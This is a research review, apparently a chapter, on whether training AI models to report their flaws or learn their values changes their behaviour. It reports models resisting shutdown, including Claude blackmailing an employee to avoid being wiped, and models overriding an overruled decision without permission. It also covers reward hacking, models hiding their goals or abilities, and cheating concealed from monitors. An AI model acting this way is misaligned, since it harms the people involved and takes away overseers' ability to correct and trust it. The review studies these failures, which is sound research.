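### The model's own mistakes

Teaching a model to give wrong answers can make it get ordinary factual questions wrong too. Li and colleagues concluded that the habit had not spread far, because the trained model showed no significant loss of ability on three difficult tests of knowledge and reasoning. But in spring 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li, two of whom had worked on that study, asked models questions that the original GPT-4.1 answers correctly. A model trained with the earlier study's method got 43% of them wrong.

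They tried to fix this by replacing the supplied wrong answers with mistakes that GPT-4.1 makes anyway. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept the questions that the model got right between 40% and 80% of the time. They then built two training sets from the same questions, one with the model's own mistakes and the other with wrong answers it never gave.

| | Trained on supplied wrong answers | Trained on its own mistakes |
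|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to questions the original gets right | 48% | 11% |
| Admitting errors when told to conceal them (score) | 48 | 5 |
| Rejecting a wrong answer of a kind it gives itself | 27% | 47% |
| Rejecting a wrong answer it never gives | 89% | 89% |

(The score in the second row is the percentage of wrong answers that the model admitted were wrong, minus the percentage of correct answers that it said were wrong. The original model also scored about 5.)

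Training on the model's own mistakes mostly preserved its accuracy, but its honesty no longer carried over well to other situations. It was also much less likely to reveal a secret goal in the longer tasks. Chaurasia and colleagues call this a negative result. (They give the original model's error rate as 9% in one place and about zero in another, so it is unclear how many of the 11% of wrong answers were due to the training.)

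The explanation may be that the model believes its own mistakes. If so, training it to call them false teaches it to say something it doesn't believe. An experiment by Li and colleagues supports this. They used hard questions to which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training the model to call that answer false, which was correct but contradicted what it seemed to believe, produced little honesty elsewhere. Training it to call the answer true produced much more.

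However, Chaurasia and colleagues found that mistakes the model made only occasionally and mistakes it made most of the time led to about the same low level of honesty about secret goals. They also ruled out that the model had merely learned to reject its own answers, since the model more willing to do this was less honest elsewhere. They tested only GPT-4.1, mostly with a single training run for each method, so the cause is still unclear.

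In these experiments, self-report training made behaviour worse. The model that was best at admitting things was also wrong far more often. A developer can avoid this by training a separate copy just to answer questions. Li and colleagues had the original GPT-4.1 do the tasks, then showed the transcripts to the trained copy and questioned it as if it had done them. The copy detected secret goals slightly less well and revealed fewer details than when it had done the tasks itself, but still did much better than the original model.

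### Rewarding a separate confession

OpenAI has tried using reinforcement learning to reward honest reports. The model does a task and receives the usual reward for it. It then writes a "confession" about what it did and receives a separate reward that depends only on how honest the confession is. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI compares this to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in, though the model keeps any reward it gained from the bad behaviour.

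This should make honesty the easiest way to earn the second reward, since the model loses nothing by admitting that it cheated. But a shortcut that earned a high score before still does, so the method gives the model no direct reason to stop taking it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models left little of their misbehaviour out of their confessions. That result is about the accuracy of the confessions, and doesn't show that the models misbehaved less.

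Training a model to confess honestly could indirectly affect its answers, because the same weights produce both. It might make the answers more honest, or it might make the model worse at the task. But a model gets its reward for an honest confession whatever it did, while Risley and Hart's preschoolers got their snack only if they had really played with the right toy.

The order in which developers introduce rewards and penalties may also matter. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) simulated a learner that could work honestly, cheat openly, hide its cheating or make a report. When the reward for reporting was added only after a penalty had led the learner to hide its cheating, 50 of 100 runs were still hiding it after 8,000 updates. When the reward was in place before the penalty, 98 of 100 runs ended in reporting. One possible reason is that most of the tasks could be solved honestly. On those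 tasks a report was false and earned less than honest work, which may have taught the learner to report less on the other tasks too. The simulations were simplified, so the numbers don't carry over to commercial models, but the results suggest that honest reports are easier to encourage early than to restore later.

### Saying what influenced an answer

*Verbalisation fine-tuning* trains models to mention an influence in their written reasoning, before they give an answer. It is meant for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developer didn't intend. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. It works as follows:

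1. The researchers add a misleading hint to a question, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", when A is wrong.
2. They fine-tune the model to say so explicitly when a hint has influenced it.
3. They then give it reinforcement learning in which new kinds of hint show which wrong answers will earn a high reward.
4. They check whether the model says that it is using these hints.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Siegel, 2025) reports that the training raised how often models mentioned such shortcuts from 11% to 94%, even with kinds of hints that the fine-tuning had not covered. But the figure doesn't measure how often they took the shortcuts. The reinforcement learning rewarded them for doing so, so we wouldn't expect them to stop. Siegel and Turpin say that the aim is to get the model to admit reward hacking, not to prevent it.

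A patient who says "I'm about to leave her because I'm scared" has a chance to reconsider before acting. A model that mentions a hint in its reasoning also does so before answering, so in principle the admission could affect the answer. To test this, researchers would need to train a model to mention hints and then measure whether it follows them less often when it gets no reward for following them.

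### An add-on that describes what training changed

A developer might instead want to know what someone else's fine-tuning has done to a model. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built a tool for this. An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and remove again. Their method has four steps:

1. Start with one model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and make hundreds of altered copies, each with a known behaviour. One copy plays down fire safety risks, for example, and another introduces errors when someone asks it to fix spelling.
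2. Train a single adapter on many of these copies at once, so that whichever copy it is attached to describes its own behaviour.
3. Train the adapter further to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones.
4. Attach it to a new altered model and ask that model about itself.

The researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, which other researchers had trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The adapter itself produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

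The adapter did less well on a model trained to exploit dozens of flaws in a scoring system. With the adapter attached, this model reported 16 of its 52 trained behaviours, compared with two without it. It never reported that it was trying to get a high score, which is what connected the behaviours and what would interest a psychodynamic therapist most.

The adapter also produces false alarms. When attached to two models that other researchers had trained to hide their abilities, it led them to claim something of this kind in 33% of responses, but it also led comparable models that weren't hiding their abilities to do so in about 16%. A developer therefore couldn't tell from one such confession whether a model was hiding its abilities, and would need to compare how often different models confessed.

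Shenoy and colleagues measured what the models reported and did not try to improve their behaviour. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, with all its flaws. *Split Personality Training*, which puts an honest "persona" in a removable adapter, treats this as an advantage. Developers can make the persona as suspicious or long-winded as they like without affecting the model that people use, but this also means the persona can't improve that model.

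### When explanations follow behaviour

When the same weights produce the reports and the behaviour, training on one can change the other. A model might then learn to accurately describe how it behaved before the training. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that this doesn't always happen.

Researchers gave the small model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and recorded whether removing the hint changed its answer. They then trained it to explain how removing the hint would change its answer, using these records as the correct explanations. During this training they also penalised it for moving away from its original answers, but its behaviour still changed somewhat.

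Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it. The training taught it to say "without the hint, my answer would change to B". After training, it answers B either way, so the explanation it learned is out of date. But the trained model tends to say, correctly, that its answer would not change. In cases where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements of people's stories, where the model might be kinder to a story told in the first person, and 63% for refusals, which could depend on the user's stated role.

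The researchers call this *introspective coupling*. It depended on several conditions:

- **Limited change in behaviour.** Without the penalty, the model's behaviour moved further, and its explanations fitted the original model better than itself.
- **Mostly correct training explanations.** In one experiment, the researchers kept updating the explanations so that a chosen share of them matched the model's current behaviour. Coupling appeared when at least 70% matched. At 60% or below, the explanations became poor altogether.
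- **Something else, not yet identified.** Changing the speed of training produced results that the match between explanations and behaviour could not account for.

Coupling persisted when the researchers instead used explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of questions at the start. However, the accuracy of the trained model's explanations of itself fell from 88% to 69%.

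Guo and colleagues also found signs that the explanations and answers had come to use the same internal processes. When they copied internal activity from one question to another, the effects on the model's answers and on its explanations were closely correlated (0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty). By contrast, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues found in their gambling experiments that they could change what models said about risk without changing what the models did.

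This is the best evidence that training can make a model's reports follow its behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour improves. The researchers were trying to keep the behaviour unchanged, and their main measure of it was how far it had moved from the original. Being able to explain its behaviour did not stop the model from changing when they added other training, such as chats with warm, empathetic replies, which tend to make models more eager to please. The model's explanations changed to match its new behaviour.

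### The fixed-point problem

Blandfort and Pawar ran into what they call a *fixed-point problem* when they fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. In an example with invented numbers, a model gives in to mistaken users 40% of the time.

1. The developer trains it to say "40%". It learns to say this, but the training also changes its behaviour, and it now gives in 30% of the time. Its report is right about the old model and ten points too high for the new one.
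2. The developer goes back to the original model and trains it to say "30%" instead. The result says 30% and gives in 28% of the time, so the error has shrunk to two points.

In this example, the rate after training is 22 plus a fifth of the rate that the model learned to report:

22 + (0.2 × 40) = 30, and 22 + (0.2 × 30) = 28.

If the developer keeps repeating this process, the rate settles at 27.5%, because 22 + (0.2 × 27.5) = 27.5. At this fixed point, a model trained to report that rate also gives in at that rate. But repeating the process doesn't always lead to a fixed point. If training a model to report "40%" made it give in 20% of the time, and training it to report "20%" made it give in 40% of the time, every report would be off by 20 percentage points, however often the developer retrained it.

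The model in the example also improved, from 40% to 28%, but those numbers were invented for the example. Training on a record of bad behaviour could just as easily make the behaviour more common.

Blandfort and Pawar ran one round of this with real models, measuring how readily the models agreed. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with its behaviour and how much that behaviour changed.

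| Model | Before training | After training, with old behaviour | After training, with new behaviour | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

DeepSeek and Gemma barely changed, so their predictions fitted the old and new behaviour about equally well. Qwen's predictions were clearly outdated, because they fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Llama changed the most, and Blandfort and Pawar say that it partly describes the model it used to be. Yet its predictions fitted its new behaviour much better than its old, which looks more like the coupling that Guo and colleagues found. A larger change in behaviour therefore doesn't always mean a more outdated report.

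Sometimes a model's predictions about itself became more accurate partly because its behaviour had become easier to predict. On a test of discrimination, the correlation between Gemma's description of itself and its behaviour rose by 0.41 after training. But predictions based only on how other models behaved also improved, by 0.12, because Gemma had become more like them, which does not necessarily mean it behaved better. That leaves a gain of about 0.29 specific to Gemma.

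The models also learned only a narrow skill. In another experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama to predict features of its response to a single prompt, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 74%. Its descriptions of how it tends to behave across many situations hardly improved; their correlation with its behaviour rose from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model processing a prompt already has information about how it will respond, so training only has to connect this information to the report. No single prompt gives the model information about how often it gives in to users in general, so it can only memorise a figure, which becomes outdated when its behaviour changes. This is a guess, but it would help explain why coupling appeared when Guo and colleagues asked about one question at a time.

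Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, used reinforcement learning to teach three models to answer questions about themselves, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. Even GPT-5.5 can get this wrong. It said that a misleading addition to a maths problem would not change its answer, but it did in nine out of ten attempts. The training improved all three models' predictions, but the researchers did not test whether it also made the models harder to mislead. Regularly updating the records of the models' behaviour made no significant difference, which may be because the training hardly changed that behaviour. The researchers also found no consistent sign that a model had special knowledge of itself, and Qwen could sometimes predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could.

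### Are honest reports useful if the behaviour stays the same?

A model's reports of its flaws can be useful even if making them doesn't change its behaviour, because a developer can act on them in ways the model can't or won't. A developer who learns that a model cheats on impossible programming tests can repair the tests, check its work more carefully, or decide not to release it. By contrast, however well the man who leaves his girlfriends explains himself, only he can change what he does.

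The reports are less useful when the problem is rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 tasks involve a secret goal, and a model admits to all ten but also makes a false confession in 1% of the others, the highest rate that Li and colleagues found. The developer would receive about 110 confessions, about 100 of them false. Checking 110 confessions is still much less work than searching 10,000 transcripts, but someone would have to check each one before acting on it. The confessions would also include secret goals that the model never achieved, because the trained model reported what it had been instructed to do, whether or not it had succeeded.

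There is less evidence that reports help with practical work. In preliminary studies by Zeng and colleagues, people could use models' self-reports to look for weaknesses or improve prompts, but the benefits were small and depended on the setting. The researchers also point out that a report explaining why a model refused a harmful request would help an attacker as well as the developer.

The greatest difficulty may come when developers use the reports to train the model. If a confession leads to a penalty, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by no longer confessing, and the developer may not be able to tell which happened. OpenAI's method avoids this by leaving the reward for the original task unchanged, but then the bad behaviour is still rewarded. A developer could use confessions to find and fix faulty tasks, without penalising the model for what it admitted.

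A separate monitor that plays no part in training would also help. In the simulations in *Fixed or just hidden?*, open cheating almost disappeared but hidden cheating continued, and an independent monitor would be expected to flag about six times as many cases as the one used in training. If confessions become rarer but such a monitor still finds as much cheating as before, the model has only stopped reporting it.

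## Does teaching a model its values, and the reasons for them, change its actions?

It can, at least in tests. Researchers have made models behave much better by training them on texts about the values they are supposed to have, or on examples in which an assistant explains its choices. The improvement is usually largest when the training includes both. But in one experiment, a small number of conflicting examples reversed a model's behaviour, though the model still endorsed its original values when asked. It is also hard to tell how much the reasons contribute, because examples that include reasons tend to be better in other ways too.

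### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic published a set of fictional scenarios that tempted AI agents to misbehave. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to stop its Claude models from blackmailing him over the affair. Claude Opus 4 had done so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's shorter version of the report, *Teaching Claude why*.

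In one excerpt, the model wrote that using the affair could count as blackmail but that its goal of serving American interests was too important to give up, and it went on to use the affair.

At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of conversations with a user, without tools for sending emails or running programs. Kutasov and colleagues think that when Claude faced an unfamiliar kind of task, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In a similar scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. The researchers also considered whether the rewards in Claude's later training had encouraged the behaviour, but this seems less likely because misbehaviour fell slightly during that kind of training.

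### Refusing, with and without reasons

The researchers first tried fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on ethical responses to scenarios like the tests. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal or avoid a shutdown by doing something unethical, and kept about 10,000 responses in which Claude did not do it. The table shows how often the model took the harmful action after this training, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amounts are in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

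| Further training | Amount | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More refusals of the same kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on plain refusals helped only a little, even though they closely matched the tests. To get responses with more ethical reasoning, the researchers gave Claude an extra instruction, for example to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training, so the trained model saw only the responses. They also repeated some comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the amount of training does not explain the difference.

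Kutasov and colleagues conclude that "the reasons matter more than the actions", but two of the responses they published differ in more than their reasons. In the one written without the extra instruction, an AI that inspects boats refuses to sabotage a rival, saying this would compromise its integrity, so even this plain refusal includes a reason. In the other, an AI that could falsify performance data discusses its obligations at more length, then plans to finish its urgent work, document the situation and object to the unfair evaluation through proper channels. A model trained on responses like this may learn why falsifying data is wrong, but it also learns what to do instead.

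### Advice about someone else's dilemma

In the most efficient training set, the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. In an example the researchers picked at random, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid is facing attacks that move faster than staff can approve a response. The architect asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to disrupt without approval. Claude declines to name a figure, explains why the people who run the grid should be involved in the decision, and suggests letting the system act alone only when its actions are easy to reverse.

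Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of refusals. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour, where training on scenarios like the tests had not reduced misbehaviour. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

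This resembles the psychoanalysts' complaint that desensitisation removes a symptom but leaves its cause. It is more convincing here than for Gordon Paul's students, because the models' problem did turn up in other situations.

The advice covered subjects related to the tests. To produce it, the researchers gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them (a willingness to take extreme action for its own interests) and asked for relevant principles. The power grid example is about how much an automated system should do without human approval, and the blackmail test raises a similar question. The training differed from the tests mainly in its form and in who had to make the decision.

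To write the advice, Claude drafted a dilemma, improved the draft and wrote a reply. It then rewrote the reply to better fit the relevant part of Anthropic's *constitution*, a document that sets out how the company wants Claude to think and behave. When the researchers skipped the improvement of the dilemmas, the rate of harmful actions was 2%, not clearly different from the rate with the full method. The rate was 19% when they skipped the final rewrite, hardly better than with no extra training.

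Practice in giving ethical advice was therefore not enough. The rewrite may have helped by adding better reasons or by correcting bad advice, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

### Documents about Claude's character

The researchers also tried training on documents. They had Claude write blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other texts that discussed the constitution or showed Claude acting on it, some of them neutral or even critical. They added fictional stories about AI systems that behaved well. In about 12,000 of these, the AI showed good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. The stories could describe the character's thoughts as well as its actions.

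Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the texts were not about blackmail. Adding the 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. Kutasov and colleagues do not know which feature of the stories mattered. Any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked as well.

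A rate of 19% is still high, and it came after general chat training with no special focus on ethics. It can't be compared directly with the 1% for the advice, because the researchers started from a different stage of training and measured only blackmail.

They also turned the documents into chats in which a user asked about Claude's values and Claude answered with the same information. Models trained on the original documents remembered the constitution better and made up fewer claims about it than models trained on the chats. This may be because models learn most of their facts from documents in pretraining. A chat might instead teach the model that the assistant tends to say such things, whether or not they are true.

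### Could the model just be reciting?

A model could learn to recite its constitution without changing its behaviour. To test for this, the researchers compared models trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents. They measured how well each model recalled facts about the constitution, how closely its answers to open questions fitted the constitution, and how often it used blackmail. Models that recalled more also gave answers that fitted the constitution more closely, and they used blackmail less often. The researchers conclude that the models had partly internalised the content.

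This is encouraging, but it has the same weakness as *b* in the mediation formula. The models with better recall had generally read more documents, which could have improved recall and behaviour separately. A better test would compare models with equal exposure to the constitution, some of which had been drilled until they could recite it. If the drilled models behaved no better, recall would not explain the improvement in behaviour.

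The models also answered differently when asked what *Claude* thinks than when asked what *you* think. The researchers take this as a sign that the models did not fully identify with the Claude character. The difference remained after training on good examples of Claude answering users, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed it. Similarly, a therapy patient might describe well how a secure person behaves in a relationship without thinking of himself as secure.

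### Does it survive further training?

Developers usually train a model with reinforcement learning after these stages, and this could undo what the model has learned. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general training, and the other three were also trained on the constitution documents. Two of those three also had high-quality chat training, on either avoiding harm or explaining Claude's values. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that behaved better before it still behaved better afterwards, both in avoiding bad behaviour and in showing admirable behaviour.

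Oddly, reinforcement learning improved recall of the constitution but not answers to open questions about values. So a model can get better at recalling its constitution without getting better at applying it, even though the two went together in the earlier comparison.

The reinforcement learning in this experiment was meant to make the models less harmful, so it had the same aim as the documents. Rewards that favour cheating would be a harder test, and the researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in that case. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used a different set of documents and found that most of the effect disappeared after training on reasoning tasks.

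Some of the improvement came from a change unrelated to values or reasons. Claude improved faster on the tests when the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations, even though the tools were no use for the user's requests. Part of Claude's original problem may have been that its safety training looked too little like its work as an agent.

### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

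The same examples can fit more than one value. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows this with chats in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. The assistant might prefer cream cheese because it is affordable, because it is American, or for no further reason.

A *model spec* is a document like Claude's constitution that describes how a model should behave. *Midtraining* is a stage between pretraining and the later training on examples. For the cheese experiment, the method has three steps:

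1. Write two specs, one that explains the cheese preferences by a belief in affordable goods and one that explains them by a fondness for American things.
2. Train one copy of a small Llama model on documents about the first spec, and another copy on documents about the second.
3. Fine-tune both copies on exactly the same chats about cheese.

The researchers then asked both copies about other subjects. The first preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The chats were identical for both copies, so the difference must have come from the documents. They either changed what the models learned from the chats about cheese or directly made them keener on cheap or American things.

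Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tried to separate these possibilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 50 for pro-American views with neither kind of training, 52 after the chats alone, 60 after the documents alone and 75 after both. The documents add 23 points when the model also has the chats, but only 10 when it doesn't:

(75 − 52) − (60 − 50) = 13.

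Those 13 points are the part of the effect that depends on combining the documents with the examples. They would be zero if the documents acted only directly. Baines and colleagues ran an approximate replication with six models and both values, which gave 12 results. Six were clearly above zero, one was marginal and five showed no clear effect. Llama showed the combined effect for America but not for affordability. So explaining a preference sometimes changes what a model learns from examples of it, but not reliably.

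### Documents and examples together

Li and colleagues also tried their method on a more serious problem: whether a model acting as a company's email agent would leak secrets or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. Their spec discussed why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and used Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to accept its end. The examples were simple conversations, with no email or other tools.

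The researchers compared the method with *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model on examples that include written reasoning about its rules. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions for two models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then examples | 5% | 7% |

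The documents and examples together did much better than either alone. But when Baines and colleagues retested the released models, they measured 11% for Qwen3 trained on both, rather than the original 7%, against 14% for Qwen3 trained on examples with written reasoning. The advantage for Qwen3 may therefore be small. For Qwen2.5 they confirmed a large advantage, 3% against 48%.

The advantage also shrank when the researchers used more examples. Training on up to 80,000 examples with written reasoning brought Qwen3 close to zero without any documents. At least on this test, the documents mainly reduced the number of examples needed to get the same result, to about a tenth as many for Qwen3.

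A reader of *Model Spec Midtraining* on the forum LessWrong also worried that a model that already has an idea of itself might treat the documents as a description of what its developers want to see, and play along. The method normally avoids this by training the model on the documents before training it to be an assistant. But one of the researchers replied that the email tests used models that were already assistants, to see whether the method would work on finished products. The models may therefore have been playing along when they behaved well in these tests.

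### What the chats added for Gemini

A team at Google DeepMind tried both kinds of training on Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. They started from a list of good traits and generated documents describing a world in which Gemini had them. They also generated chats in which the assistant showed the traits without mentioning the list. They then ran four tests unlike the training. In one, the model played a therapist whose client had delusions and tried to get the therapist to confirm them. In another, an AI auditor tried for five turns to make the model act against one of the traits. The other two gave the model tools and a reason to misuse them.

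The chats improved behaviour on every alignment test, though sometimes only mildly. The documents helped on most of the tests, often adding to the effect of the chats. But the documents were much better than the chats at teaching the model to name its values in answer to open questions such as "What are three important values?" The team's early models got better at this before they behaved any better in conversation, so they could list traits that they did not reliably show.

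Google DeepMind's result complements Anthropic's, in which recall and behaviour rose together. If the Google DeepMind team had tested only recall, they would have thought their early models were a success.

Both kinds of training also had side effects. The team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and each of their examples was reasonable, but the trained model asked all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Document training took weeks to get right and often damaged the model's abilities. This damage can distort the safety tests, because a model that can no longer use its email tool can't leak anything with it, and may even make up an excuse for not acting.

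### Do the reasons matter, or only better examples?

The cheese experiment changes the reasons but keeps the examples the same, so it separates their effects, though only for mild preferences. Li and colleagues came closer to the practical question by comparing three specs that shared the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third added more detailed rules until it was as long as the second. The researchers used equal amounts of training material for each.

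Explanations and extra rules both reduced harmful actions. This suggests that much of the benefit of explaining a rule comes from the added detail about what it requires, which a developer could provide without giving reasons.

Explaining the rules did seem to make models less likely to twist them to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time when trained on the bare rules, 12% with extra rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. A model that has learned what a rule is for may be less likely to read it as permission for something else. But the explanations also covered why the model should follow the rules, and that could have reduced the twisting even if the model didn't understand the particular rule.

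Baines and colleagues tested whether describing a rule to a model can change its behaviour without later training examples of that rule. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews under a charter that requires them to share out the work fairly and ignore cost. Their documents covered seven clauses of the charter, but the later training examples involved only five. The larger of two models followed the other two clauses 53% of the time if it had read about the charter, and 19% if it hadn't. For the smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. When the researchers replaced worked examples of those two clauses in the documents with general descriptions, the benefit shrank in both models. This suggests that models that seem to learn from a description may be learning partly from the examples in it.

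They found a similar problem with an invented programming language. The documents described all of its rules, and the later training demonstrated four of them. As this training went on, the models used four other rules less often. The largest model followed these 75% of the time before the later training and 50% after it.

A model's good behaviour can also spread beyond its training examples without first training it on documents that explain its values. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction to an OpenAI model's ordinary reinforcement learning. On 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and cheating, the resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. Training on conversations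 about health alone also improved behaviour on other subjects. However, one of the rewarded traits was explaining one's own thinking, so the model was not trained on actions alone.

None of these experiments keeps the assistant's actions word for word the same and changes only the explanation that follows. Researchers could do this by training three models on the same actions, one with sound reasons for each action, one with irrelevant reasons of the same length, and one with no reasons. If the model trained with sound reasons did best on a held-out test, the quality of the example actions could not explain the difference.

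### When a few examples say otherwise

Baines and colleagues also used the voyages to show that documents about values can determine what a model learns from examples. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, the larger of the two models, on documents about clerks who followed the charter, and another copy on documents about clerks who always chose the cheapest crew. They then trained both copies on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the two choices later differed, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

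The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that went against the documents. After this change, the copy trained on the charter followed it only 13% of the time, and the other copy chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. But the charter copy's knowledge and endorsement of the charter stayed about the same, and it was about as likely as before to state a preference for following rules over making a profit.

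Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect in another model, Gemma, although the rewards did not favour either motive. When Gemma reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

This task is simple and artificial, and in most cases the researchers trained only one model for each condition. A real developer would also train on many more kinds of example. In the email tests, training on documents about the spec gave some protection against bad examples. When 2% of the examples for Qwen2.5 showed bad behaviour, harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, but reached 65% without them. With 20% bad examples, the model trained on the documents behaved as badly as the original model. Developers can't check every example, and a few bad ones can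 weaken the method this much, so they need to monitor the model's behaviour carefully.

### What is known of newer models

Most of the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their underlying models. Anthropic has applied the methods to every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5. It reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the original tests. Haiku 4.5's result is weaker evidence of good values, because the model was trained on similar scenarios. Anthropic also changed many other parts of its training at the same time, so the perfect scores can't show how much the constitution or the reasons contributed.

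Newer models still misbehave in unfamiliar scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model objects to an experiment at an AI company but has been overruled. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in between two and 13 of 20 runs, depending on the model, though they told the team what they had done. The researchers were searching for failures, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. The models may also have been acting on their values, since the experiment raised a concern about AI welfare, and teaching a model to care about something can give it a reason to overrule people.

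Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model up to that point, with particularly high scores for following the constitution. But such assessments can miss serious problems. Anthropic had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to Opus 4.8's, yet Mythos 5 was the model involved in the July 2026 security incident.

### Is this insight?

Teaching a model Claude's constitution mostly doesn't give it insight in the sense used for patients. A patient gains insight by understanding a pattern he already has, such as leaving whenever a relationship becomes serious. The constitution describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. A model that learns it may know that Claude does not blackmail people, without learning that it tends to blackmail people itself when it is about to be replaced, or why.

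After training on the advice, a model in the blackmail scenario went through its options, rejected blackmail as manipulative, and accepted that the company had the right to wipe it. It reasoned well about what to do but did not mention any tendency of its own that it had to guard against. In this case, the researchers worked out the pattern and where it might have come from, and they used their explanation to choose the training.

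The documents are more like the teacher who told a class of untidy children that they were tidy. The advice is like one half of the hypocrisy experiments, in which people urged others to do the right thing. In the condom experiment, this had no visible effect by itself. The comparison is loose, because thousands of training examples change a model's weights directly, while a student who records one speech can easily forget it.

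Researchers could test something closer to insight by training one model on accurate accounts of how it had behaved under pressure and what seemed to trigger that behaviour, and another on documents about the intended character. They would give both models the same examples of good behaviour and compare them on a held-out test. Kutasov and colleagues kept such accounts out of their documents by telling the model that wrote the documents never to show Claude behaving badly, in case the trained model learned that this was how it behaved.

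## Can a description of a model make itself true?

A description of a model can make itself true to some extent. After training on a few hundred short remarks expressing a belief about themselves, such as that they are incapable, models have acted more as if they held that belief, even in tasks the remarks hardly touched on. Training on documents about how AI systems behave has also changed models' choices, but mostly on tests that resembled the documents. The effect was usually small or absent in more realistic tasks or after further training.

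Training a model to report its flaws could make a real flaw worse, or create one if the report is false. This could happen if the model learns to say "I give in when users push back" by playing a character who gives in. Developers can hope that favourable descriptions also come true, as may have happened with the schoolchildren who were repeatedly told they were tidy.

*Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), by the Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner, raised the worry about AI in general. Models read many stories and forum posts about dangerous AI during pretraining, and may learn from these how an AI is supposed to behave. Turner still called this "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

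### Learning to react like someone who feels incapable

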